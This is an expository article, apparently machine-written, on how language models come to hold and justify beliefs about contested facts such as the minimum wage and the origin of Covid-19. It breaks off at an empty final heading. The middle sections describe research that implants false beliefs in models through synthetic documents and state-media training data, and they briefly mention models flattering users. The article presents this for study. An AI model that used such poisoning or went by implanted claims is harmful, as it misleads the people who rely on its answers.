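# How language models should justify and revise beliefs about contested facts

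## What is a contested fact, and can a language model hold a belief about one?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them about nearly everything, including contested facts. A contested fact is a factual question on which informed people or credible sources give conflicting answers, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment or where Covid-19 came from.

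Contested facts don't depend on what one cares about, unlike the answers to pure value questions such as whether a country should accept more inequality for the sake of growth. For example, whether a particular rise in the minimum wage reduced employment depends on what happened to employment, even if nobody ever finds out.

### Why people disagree about facts

Economists have studied the minimum wage for decades, with plenty of data, and still disagree about how it affects employment. Nobody can observe how many jobs a state would have had if it hadn't raised its minimum wage, so researchers compare it with other places or earlier years, and different comparisons give different answers. Some studies find little or no job loss, while others find losses, mostly among teenagers and other low-paid workers.

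The dispute over human-caused warming is different. *Drawing the Boundaries of Controversy* (Enzmann, Jäger and Lindau, 2026), a study of how German teacher educators decide which climate views to admit to the classroom, notes that climate scientists broadly agree on the cause, while denial persists in public debate and in some far-right parties. The cause of warming barely qualifies as a contested fact, since the informed sources agree, but it is still a useful test case because people ask models about it as though it were open. The philosopher Emily Robertson likewise separates disputes among experts alone from disputes between experts and a large part of the public, according to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog's summary of her work. She reserves the label of maximum controversy for questions with both kinds of disagreement. The minimum wage comes close to having both.

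The origin of Covid-19 remains contested because key evidence is missing. The virus may have passed to people from an animal, perhaps through the wildlife trade, or it may have escaped during research in Wuhan. Specialists differ on how strongly the existing evidence favours the animal route. Nobody has identified an infected animal that would confirm that route, and China has not released records that international investigators requested.

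On some questions, such as how many people are poor, two sources can give different numbers without either having made a mistake. One may count everyone below a fixed income, and another everyone below 60 per cent of the median income. If all incomes doubled and prices stayed the same, the first count would fall but the second would not change.

Real disputes mix these causes. Part of the minimum wage argument, for instance, turns on whether "employment" means jobs or hours worked.

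### Two tests for calling a question open

Philosophers of education have proposed rival tests for whether a question is controversial, because teachers must decide which questions to present as settled and which to leave to the class. *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion* (Bertucio, 2016) describes the two most relevant here. Under Charles Bailey's behavioural criterion, an issue is controversial if a number of people in fact disagree about it. Under Robert Dearden's epistemic criterion, it is controversial only if people can hold opposing views on it without going against reason. Dearden uses "reason" to mean the knowledge and methods of checking available at the time, so an issue can stop being controversial. For example, people could once reasonably disagree about the far side of the moon.

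Michael Hand published the best-known defence of the epistemic criterion in 2008. He argued that a teacher who stays neutral wherever people disagree gives pupils the message that "consensus, rather than evidence or argument, is the proper warrant for belief".

The two criteria classify the cause of global warming differently. It is an open question under the behavioural criterion because denial is common in public debate, but a closed one under the epistemic criterion because the evidence leaves no reasonable room for denial. Enzmann and colleagues warn that treating it as open risks false balance, which means presenting two positions as evenly supported when the evidence clearly favours one. As responses to warming, a carbon price and better flood defences both have rational support, and the choice between them is open under either criterion.

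| Question | Source of the dispute | Do people in fact disagree? | Does the evidence permit reasonable disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a higher minimum wage cost jobs? | Experts read the evidence differently | Yes | Yes |
| Do humans cause recent warming? | Part of the public rejects the expert view | Yes | No |
| Where did Covid-19 come from? | Decisive evidence is missing or withheld | Yes | Yes |
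| How many people are poor? | Sources use different definitions | Yes | Mainly about which definition to use |

The epistemic criterion has a weak point, which is that somebody has to judge what the evidence permits. Bertucio argues that without shared standards of reasoning, this judgement reflects only the opinion of the majority or the loudest, so the epistemic test becomes the behavioural one. Dearden also saw this danger, and conceded that serious people can disagree about whether a question is still open. The objection is strongest for moral questions, and Bertucio grants that scientific ones give less trouble. But it still applies to them, as in the minimum wage debate, where people disagree about which studies count as good evidence.

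Hand's argument has also been criticized. In *When to teach for belief*, Tillson (2017) points out that a teacher who sets a maths problem and withholds the answer does not lead anyone to think that there is no answer. Tillson keeps the epistemic criterion for matters where a wrong belief is harmful, such as whether smoking causes cancer, and wants expert consensus before a teacher promotes a view. Hand still defends the argument in *Revisited* (2026), which surveys the objections to the 2008 article and rebuts one about values.

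A later version of the criterion fits language models better than the original. In *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling* (2023), Tillson restates it as the aim that students' confidence should be proportional to the evidence. This version doesn't require sorting every question into open or closed, so claims about warming and the minimum wage can simply warrant different degrees of confidence.

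### What a model learns and what it reads

A model's answer to any of these questions draws on two places, its training and the text in front of it.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers have the model predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage, then adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next token more probable. They repeat this over an enormous amount of text. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), a good model given the words "New Orleans is in" puts high probability on "Louisiana" and hardly any on "banana". Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. In one common method, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, people rate them, and further training makes answers like the better-rated ones more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein note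 that this makes models better at telling users what they want to hear, which is a problem when the user has already taken a side.

After that the weights usually stay fixed. The context changes from one conversation to the next. It is all the text the model reads when it answers, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any attached documents. Many assistants also retrieve documents, using a search program to find passages that look relevant and insert them into the context before the model replies. If the model states a view on the minimum wage with no documents in the context, that view is a trained-in belief, stored in the weights. A view that the model takes from an attached study lasts only as long as the study stays in the context, unless the product has a separate memory that saves it.

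Views also come in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. With people, researchers can elicit it honestly by paying for accuracy. Suppose a forecaster announces the probability x, and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim turns out true and 1 − x² dollars if it turns out false. If the forecaster's real credence is p, the expected payment is

p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)(1 − x²),

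which is highest at x = p. Honesty pays best. The trick does not carry over to a model, which cannot receive the money and, as Herrmann and Levinstein observe, might not care about it anyway.

A language model's next-word probabilities estimate what text is likely to come next, so they can't be read directly as its degrees of belief. A model continuing a speech by a flat-earther should give the word "flat" a high probability, whatever else it has learned about the Earth.

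### What "belief" can mean for a model

Many philosophers give functional accounts of belief, which define it by the role it plays, a role that either neurons or silicon could fill. One such account is interpretationism, which *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) applies to language models. It holds that a system has beliefs, roughly, if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts a similar working definition from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, on which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps us predict what it does.

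Functional accounts of belief differ on whether language models have beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act, have beliefs if dispositions to behave and reason are enough. A theorist who defines the role of belief using the empirical science of human minds may deny that they do, because their internal workings are so different from ours.

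The predictive version has the advantage of being testable, and Smolin and Wilder (2026) test it in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They reason that if a model really has something like a 60 per cent belief that a patient has kidney disease, that belief should govern the probability it reports, the tests it recommends and the bets it accepts.

One study gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf (in which players try to identify the secret wolf), and predicting the direction of social science results. It collected 16 responses for every case. Some prompts requested a probability, others a decision, and several put the same decision in different words. For example, a bet that wins r points if an event happens and loses one point if it does not is worth accepting when the credence p is above 1/(r + 1), because r × p then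 exceeds 1 − p. With r = 2 the threshold is one third, so the bet poses the same decision as an instruction to act whenever the probability exceeds 33 per cent, or a statement that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm.

Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model in which a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, drives all 16 responses. For a yes-or-no decision,

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z,

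where α and β are constants for each prompt and β is positive, so that a stronger belief never makes "yes" less likely. They inferred z from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models this worked well: the predictions put outcomes in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. For the weaker ones it worked much less well, and those models also let the wording sway them, often demanding a higher probability before acting when the prompt presented the choice as a bet. With the best models, the single probability that the model stated in words captured over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all its other responses together. This is useful to know, because it means that simply asking a strong model how likely something is gives a decent reading of whatever guides its decisions.

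Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for probabilities after each line of reasoning. Differences between the lines of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in a model's answers on that case. So the same model, given the same evidence, can reach different credences in two conversations, and what it believes depends partly on the conversation. None of the three domains is a public controversy, though the forecasts of experiments come closest.

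#### Looking inside

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs in a language model, and propose looking for them in the model's internal activity. The usual tool is a probe, a small separate program that takes this activity as the model processes a sentence and outputs whether the model treats the sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for judging whether a probe has found something belief-like, each of which can be met to varying degrees.

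The first standard, accuracy, requires the representation to be right about things the model should know. Coherence requires it to follow the rules of logic and probability, and to stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. Uniformity requires it to take the same form across subjects, so that a probe that works for the locations of cities also works for economics. The last standard, use, requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text. Researchers can check this by altering the representation and seeing whether the answers get worse.

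Existing probes have not worked well. One early probe scored over 80 per cent on common facts, but its score fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

A deeper difficulty with contested facts is that we can only check a probe's accuracy on claims whose truth is already known. This rules out "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" and most of the other claims we would want a probe for. On settled claims, "true" coincides with "accepted by scientists" and with "believed by most Westerners", so a probe that tracked either of those instead of truth would still pass. On contested claims the three can differ, so a probe's accuracy on settled claims doesn't show that it tracks truth on contested ones.

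Uniformity is also in doubt. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports an experiment on Google's Gemma 3 27B. With no prior conversation, the model answered 77.8 per cent of a set of questions about chakras correctly. After a conversation about chakras it answered none correctly, though it still scored 95 per cent on general facts. A conversation about consciousness had a similar but smaller effect on questions about consciousness, and there the internal signal that had separated factual from non-factual answers reversed. The model may have changed its view or may have been playing along. It is hard to tell which because, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out, models readily take the description of a situation as a cue to play a role.

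#### The case against

The most direct sceptical argument is that a language model only predicts text. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a bare model does not really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is "sequence prediction". Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how a system earns the reward. Evolution selected human beings for reproduction, yet people track the truth some of the time because doing so helps them survive and reproduce. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so makes true sentences easier to predict. The reply seems right, but it shows only that predicting text is compatible with having beliefs, and leaves open whether any model has them.

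Other doubts remain. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes a model that begins with no commitment to any set of beliefs, and whose context narrows down the beliefs of a hypothetical author. On this view, the beliefs belong to that author rather than to the model. DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?* raises the practical question of which belief we should attribute to a model that argues persuasively for a claim and flatly denies it in a slightly different setting. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) holds that even if a model's words refer to things in the world, this would not justify attributing mental properties to the model. It finds no strong evidence that models have genuine intentionality, the philosopher's term for a mind's being about something.

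### How steady the answers are

If a model's answer changes whenever a question is reworded, there is little point in calling it a view. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) put 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics to models of that period, including GPT-4o. They varied the wording, language and format, and measured how much the distribution of answers changed. Large models were fairly consistent, about as much as the 165 people in the study or more so. They were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. Models with only pretraining were equally consistent across topics, which suggests that post-training introduces the unevenness. These questions were about values, though, and models might behave differently on disputed facts.

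There is some evidence that language models do not answer consistently on contested facts. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) tested models on factual topics while varying the demographic group of the person asking. Answers were less consistent on politically sensitive or empirically unsettled topics, such as immigrant crime and the effect of AI on employment, although consistency varied less between topics than between models. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that some stances reversed when the language of the prompt changed. One suggested reason is that, for example, Greek documents more often support the Greek side in the dispute over the Aegean islands, while Turkish documents more often support the Turkish side.

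Flipped answers alone do not show that a model has no real view on a controversial question. The equation that Smolin and Wilder used shows why. With α set to 0 and β to 4, purely for illustration, a model with a steady belief of 0.95 will practically never answer "no", while a model with an equally steady belief of 0.55 will answer "no" about 31 times in 100. The second model's answers vary because its belief is close to 0.5, where small disturbances can change a yes-or-no answer, and a belief near 0.5 may be appropriate on a contested question. Asking for a probability avoids the problem. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) finds that some mismatches between ways of asking occur because the model declines to take a position or addresses a side issue, and concludes that such mismatches need not mean an unstable stance.

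Rewording tests one belief at a time. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measure how a belief holds up beside everything else the model accepts. Their example is a model that gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. The belief about Oslo is the more fragile of the two. For a claim P that the model believes, they define

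stability of P = the share of claims x for which Pr(P | x) > t.

Here x runs over all the other claims in the test set that the model does not reject, Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given x, and t is the lowest probability among the model's beliefs. A score of 1 means that no such claim would make the model stop believing P. The probabilities are estimates from probes of 12 open models of modest size.

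Average stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.71 for the uses of medicines and 0.74 for the meanings of words. The probability a model assigned to a claim explained less than half of the variation in the claim's stability, so a belief's stability is distinct from its strength. Dies and colleagues also paired beliefs of equal probability and had a simulated user challenge them. The less stable belief changed more, on average, in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the effect was small and clearly above zero in only 11 of them. A false belief can also be very stable, so these results don't show how a model should respond to such challenges.

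All of this evidence concerns uncontested facts, such as Surat being in India. Nobody has yet published the same measurement for contested questions about the minimum wage or the origin of Covid-19, where one would expect lower scores.

### Doing without the word

A modest sense of "belief" is enough for contested facts. In this sense, a model believes a claim if it endorses the claim, gives reasons for it and draws inferences from it. This implies nothing about consciousness. Smolin and Wilder allow that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything.

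Such a sceptic can still ask nearly all the questions that follow. An encyclopedia has no beliefs, but an entry in it can rest on good or bad evidence, lag behind the research, or count one study twice. The same is true of a model's answers. Instead of asking how far a study should move the model's belief, the sceptic can ask how much the probability that the model reports should change when the study enters its context. The answer matters just as much to the person relying on the model. But the sceptic can no longer describe models as sincere or insincere. Lying, for example, means asserting something one believes to be false, so a model without beliefs cannot lie to its users, though it can still mislead them.

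## How does a model come to hold a view on a disputed question?

The claim that a higher minimum wage reduces employment appears many times in pretraining text, including textbooks, newspaper columns, research papers and online arguments. The opposite claim appears too, and nobody marks which passages are right. A model's view on the question comes first from this mixture and then from post-training.

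### Repetition and variety

A single passage that states a claim has little lasting effect on a model's weights. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) inserted new facts into the training of a small model, OLMo-1B, and measured how its knowledge of them faded as training continued on other text. Repetition counteracts this fading, whether or not the repeated statement is true. *Retentive or Forgetful?* (2023) found that pretrained models gradually retain facts they see repeatedly, although learning a closely related fact weakens the memory of the earlier one. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the number of times a fact appears in the pretraining text strongly predicts whether the model can recall it, across languages and from early in training.

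The variety of documents a model is trained on affects how widely it applies a claim. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on 40,000 artificial documents that all supported the same false claim, and changed only how diverse the documents were. Paraphrases of a single description were enough to make a model repeat the claim when asked directly, but diverse documents were much better at getting it to use the claim in other problems. A slogan about the minimum wage might teach a model little more than the slogan. The same idea spread over payroll advice, economics lectures and histories of restaurant chains might also change the model's estimate of how many staff a café will hire next year.

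### When the texts contradict each other

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next word, whoever wrote it, and has no step at which the model compares the two sides of a dispute. According to *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025), when the training text conflicts, the model is likely either to give several answers with similar probabilities or to give whichever answer was most common.

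Yet models often prefer the correct answer even when wrong ones are common. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, looked for the conditions under which this happens. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. He then calculated

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong answer)].

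A model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50 per cent. A model with 86 million weights, tiny by current standards, scored 59 per cent when the errors were random. When the errors all followed one false rule, it scored 48.8 per cent, so it showed no preference for the truth. The more usual test compares the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time, and on that test the same model scored 87 per cent with random errors. Much of that apparent success arises because random errors divide their probability among many different answers.

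The minimum wage dispute looks more like the case of the consistent rule. According to one economic theory, employers buy less labour when its price rises. According to another, employers with little competition for workers hold wages down, so a moderate rise in the minimum wage need not reduce employment. Each theory generates a large, internally consistent body of text, and Krestnikov's result suggests that predicting text will not by itself favour the true one. His experiment was on arithmetic, so applying it to economics is a large extrapolation, and one of his false rules did lose ground to the truth, for reasons he could not identify. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that errors on contested facts cancel out as misprints do.

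### One model, many authors

If training matches the frequencies in the text, a model's belief should resemble a vote among the people who wrote it. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, point out that such a vote can produce contradictory verdicts even when no individual voter holds contradictory views. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

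Suppose three economists consider a particular rise in the minimum wage.

| | Did wage bills rise sharply? | Do employers cut jobs if wage bills rise sharply? | Did the rise cost jobs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Economist B | Yes | No | No |
| Economist C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

B thinks employers passed the cost on to customers, and C thinks the rise was too small to matter. A, B and C each hold a consistent position. But a majority accepts each of three claims that cannot all be true, namely that wage bills rose sharply, that employers cut jobs when this happens, and that no jobs were lost. A model that learned each claim separately, according to its share of the votes, could output all three in one conversation.

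The contradiction comes from turning vote shares into yes-or-no verdicts. The shares are consistent if the model treats them as credences of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. The rules of probability require a credence in job losses of at least 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3, and the third share is exactly that. The credences become inconsistent if the model is more confident than the vote. With credences of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, for example, the third is too low, because it should be at least 0.6.

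To see whether models really aggregate this way, Betz and Richardson simulated 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author held a consistent ranking of some of 200 items and wrote short texts about it in an artificial language. The researchers trained a new model on each society's texts, then compared its degree of belief in each sentence with the authors' vote share. Where more than two thirds of the authors expressed a view, the typical gap was only 0.10 to 0.15. Where no author did, it was 0.34 to 0.44, so the model's beliefs on neglected questions were not a vote at all. The models inherited their societies' inconsistencies, and most were also more confident than the vote shares warranted. (The test for inconsistency was stricter than probability theory requires, and would count even 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 as a violation.)

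The proposed remedy is based on reflective equilibrium, an idea from the philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls. In reflective equilibrium, a person repeatedly adjusts beliefs that fit badly together until they settle. At each of 600 steps, the model received sentences that it strongly believed and wrote texts drawing out their implications. It then trained on the texts it gave the highest probability. This made the models substantially more consistent and reduced their overconfidence, and their beliefs eventually stopped shifting. It is not yet known whether the method would work on a model trained on natural language. The method also doesn't determine which belief the model should give up. In the example, the model could restore consistency by accepting that jobs were lost, by denying that wage bills rose sharply, or by denying that employers respond with cuts. Only evidence about that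 particular rise can show which of these is right.

### A different crowd in each language

The people who write about a dispute in Russian are mostly not the people who write about it in Ukrainian. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate twenty statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. Some statements concerned the war's causes, such as whether NATO's expansion bears substantial responsibility, and others concerned what was justified. On a scale from −100 (full agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements) to 100 (full agreement with the pro-Russian ones), the average was −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Answers leaned towards Ukraine in every language, though to different degrees. Across 35 countries, more Russia-leaning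 answers correlated with more favourable public opinion of Russia (a correlation of 0.57).

This correlation has other possible explanations. For instance, models have less practice in languages such as Sango, and poor comprehension could pull the ratings towards the middle. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that training text is responsible. The researchers found that about 1.6 per cent of the Chinese documents in a large open training collection matched state-coordinated media, some 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. They then gave an open model, Llama 2 13B, extra pretraining on such media. After as few as 6,400 documents, it answered Chinese prompts about Chinese politics more favourably to the government than the original model did nearly 80 per cent of the time. Human raters also found commercial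 models' Chinese answers more favourable than their English ones in 75 per cent of comparisons. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* reports a similar audit of GPT-5.5 covering 38 countries, in which answers in the local language favoured those in power more where the media were less free.

Studies differ on how much the language of a prompt changes a model's answers. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) asked models to judge disputes between countries and found only marginal differences between English, Russian, French and Chinese prompts. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found the most libertarian-left answers in English and more centrist or right-leaning ones in Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian. The size of the effect probably depends on the subject and on how differently people write about it in each language.

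### Do models learn whom to trust?

Unlike a vote, a sensible reader gives some authors more weight than others. Pretraining makes it hard for a model to do the same because, as *The SMeL Test* (2025) notes, the text usually comes without source labels. The model has to infer the source from clues such as style.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can pick up a clue to a source's reliability. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a model on definitions (for example, that "xyz" means Cleopatra) mixed with questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions that always fitted the answers were tagged with one random string of letters, and definitions that never did were tagged with another. In a second stage, the model trained on new definitions with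 the same two tags but no questions. It later answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The second stage contained no evidence of which definitions were correct, so the model had learned from the first stage to take more from definitions with that tag.

The effect was small, first became noticeable in models with about a billion weights, and grew with size. When the researchers asked the models directly who an alias stood for, definitions with a new tag did even better than those with the reliable tag. That looks more like learned distrust of the bad source than learned trust in the good one. The researchers could not fully explain the effect and had tested it only on toy data.

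*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that the model infers a source's reliability because that would explain the pattern in the training data. *Fresh in memory* (2025) found that a model's internal activity contains information about how recently it trained on something, which could in principle help it tell newer claims from older ones. Slocum and colleagues, however, found that false claims took hold almost equally well whether their artificial documents attributed them to well-known institutions, invented ones or nobody in particular. This may be compatible with the evidence that models learn which sources are reliable. The tags in the earlier experiment had a track record that the model could learn from, whereas Slocum and colleagues' documents all supported the same claim, so the model had no conflicting claims to weigh by credibility.

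Trained models hold views about real publications. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found internal features in models that process both images and text that represent the New York Times, Reuters and the BBC as credible and tabloids as not credible. When the publication's reputation conflicted with the quality of an article's sourcing, the publication counted about 1.8 times as much, so a badly sourced story under a respected name was still represented as credible.

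### Implanting a false belief

Researchers can study how a model learns claims by training it on false ones. Slocum and colleagues had a language model write news articles, textbook passages and other documents that took a false claim for granted. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They did this for each of 24 false claims.

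They measured the depth of the resulting belief in three ways. The first was whether the model used the claim in tasks that never mentioned it. For example, a model that had learned to bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F should use that temperature when writing code for a smart oven. The second was whether the belief survived challenges, including four rounds of argument with another model. The third was whether probes of the model's internal activity classified the claim as true or false.

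Models readily came to believe plausible falsehoods in their training. Some were about recent events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022, and others were technical, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air. Warning a model that its training had included something false, and telling it to reason from first principles, only slightly weakened most of these beliefs. Longer reasoning also had little effect. In one case, a model's reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but its final answer was still 450°F.

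Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The probability the model had assigned to a claim before this training accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the variation in how well training implanted it. A stricter probe, designed to separate implanted falsehoods from truths, detected most of the falsehoods but missed all the false events dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five dated before.

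Putting a false claim in the prompt worked less well, because the model would use the claim but often abandoned it when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models specifically to absorb claims from their instructions, but the models still abandoned these beliefs more easily under pushback than beliefs implanted by training on documents.

In the one direct test of whether contested claims can be implanted, *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on artificial documents about factory farming, the gig economy and the overdiagnosis of disease. The training changed the models' attitude on direct questions, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour in practical tasks. One might have expected a broader change, because contested claims are plausible almost by definition. Perhaps the large amount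 of existing text on both sides of these subjects kept the models' other views from changing. Such a model repeats a claim without drawing inferences from it, which falls short of believing it.

Implanting false facts can also disturb a model's other beliefs. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that training on false facts such as the baking temperature shifted models' confidence in a range of unrelated true and false statements. The beliefs they had held most confidently shifted the most, becoming less certain. Training on mathematical text also caused a shift, so the falsehood of the facts may not be the only cause.

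### What post-training changes

Post-training can change a model's answer on the minimum wage without adding any evidence about it. People's ratings reach the assistant through a reward model, a separate model that scores answers and that developers train to predict which of two answers raters will prefer. The usual formula is

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / [1 + e^−(a − b)],

where a and b are the scores of the two answers. Suppose A says that moderate rises cost few jobs, B says that they cost many, and raters are evenly split. The scores are then equal. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers what happens if something systematically tilts the raters so that 53 per cent prefer A. The gap between the scores becomes ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. Collecting more ratings of the same kind does not remove it, because the tilt is not random noise.

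Training the assistant on these scores can turn a slight preference among raters into a fairly firm view. In a standard version of this training, the ideal result multiplies the assistant's original odds of giving A rather than B by e^(0.12/β), where 0.12 is the gap between the two scores and β sets how strongly the training holds the assistant to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, an assistant that used to give each answer half the time would give A about 77 per cent of the time.

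Rewarding truth instead of popularity does not necessarily remove a model's political lean. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested this with models of that time in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They trained reward models of three sizes on four collections of true and false statements about everyday facts, science and similar subjects, then used the models to score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning political statements. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. The lean was strongest on labour unions and reversed on taxation, while the minimum wage did not stand out. Existing reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left.

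The cause is still unclear. The researchers had removed the little political content they found in the training data, and differences in wording seemed to explain the lean in only one of the four collections. The lean is also hard to interpret. Where the evidence favours one side, as on the cause of global warming, scoring that side higher may simply be accurate. But many of the paired statements express values, which scientific facts can't settle. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) suggests a likely source, since a reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model and keeps some of its biases. This seems to conflict with earlier research, cited by Fulay and colleagues, in which pretrained models leaned further right before fine-tuning than after it.

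Conversations seem to affect a model's behaviour more broadly than documents do. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* also trained models on liberal and conservative conversations. The political shift was weaker on questions further from the original subjects, but it still affected a practical task that tested for gender bias, whereas the documents on contested topics had no such effect.

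Developers can also write down principles for good answers and have a model apply them. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a reward model built from written criteria picks the best of several candidate answers, and the assistant trains on that answer. Giving more weight to a political lean changes which answers the assistant learns from, even though the questions stay the same.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses a written guide to political manipulation to train models against it. For one group of prompts, a judge model scores each answer for balance and for helpfulness, and the reward is the product of the two scores, so an evasive answer earns nothing however balanced it is. The training made models substantially more even-handed, but the reward has no separate term for what the evidence supports. That may do little harm on the minimum wage,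 but rewarding balanced framing on the cause of global warming could teach a model false balance.

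## What could justify a model's belief, and are the reasons it gives the real ones?

Suppose a model states that a moderate rise in the minimum wage eliminates few jobs. The view came from conflicting text and raters' preferences, and nobody laid out the evidence during training and had the model weigh it. The view could still be justified, meaning reasonable to hold whether or not it turns out to be true. A doctor who relies on a test that is right 99 times in 100 has a justified belief even when the test is wrong.

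### Three accounts of justification

Evidentialism, which the philosophers Richard Feldman and Earl Conee defended in 1985, is the view that a belief is justified if it fits the evidence the believer has. The view is easy to apply to a model that has just read three studies of the minimum wage, because the evidence is in its context and anyone can check whether the answer fits. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) takes roughly this approach, treating justification as the evidence researchers give a model along with a question. Models in that study answered with high confidence when the evidence was relevant and with low confidence when it was not, as an evidentialist would want.

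Beliefs that come from training are harder to justify. The training text changed the model's weights, but the model usually has no record of which passages did so and cannot reread them. People forget their sources too. In an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, Sally once read in a newspaper that broccoli is good for you, and she still believes it but no longer remembers where she read it. Most of us would call her belief reasonable. An evidentialist can reply that Sally's confident memory is itself evidence, since her memory is usually right. The equivalent for a model would be its confidence, but that is weaker evidence. Slocum and colleagues implanted false claims in models, which then defended those claims when challenged.

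A model can recall a lot of evidence on request, including studies of the minimum wage and the standard objections to them. But philosophers distinguish having good reasons for a belief from holding the belief because of those reasons. A juror might hear conclusive evidence of guilt but vote to convict because of the defendant's accent. That juror has good reasons for the verdict but didn't base it on them. Similarly, a model may list studies that support its view without holding the view because of them.

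According to Goldman's own account, reliabilism (1979), a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. Sally's belief is therefore justified even though she has forgotten its source, provided that the newspaper and her memory are both mostly right. Reliabilism suits language models well because it doesn't require a record of sources or an understanding of what truth is. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar view, though it notes that some scholars deny that AI systems have justified beliefs in the way people do.

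It is hard to say which process produced the belief, which philosophers call the generality problem. A model might be right about geography 99 per cent of the time and about disputed economics 60 per cent of the time. Its view on the minimum wage comes from a reliable process if the process is "answering factual questions", but from a poor one if it is "answering disputed questions in economics". The narrower description is more useful to someone who wants to know about the minimum wage, but nobody can count how many disputed questions the model gets right.

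The third account bases justification on testimony, meaning what other people say or write. Marchal and colleagues point out that nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone depends on experts and journalists. Philosophers who follow David Hume think a hearer needs independent grounds for trusting a speaker, while those who follow Thomas Reid think a hearer may believe what people say unless there is reason for doubt.

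Nearly all of a model's trained-in beliefs rest on testimony, and the model has almost no observations of its own to check them against. Hume's standard, which requires evidence that a source is reliable, is hard for it to meet because most pretraining text has no source labels, even if models pick up some clues to reliability. Reid's standard, which allows trust in testimony unless there is reason to doubt it, is easier to meet in general, but not for contested facts, where conflicting reports give reason for doubt. Search results with names and dates restore some of the missing source information, so the model can take account of who is speaking.

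### Can a model know anything?

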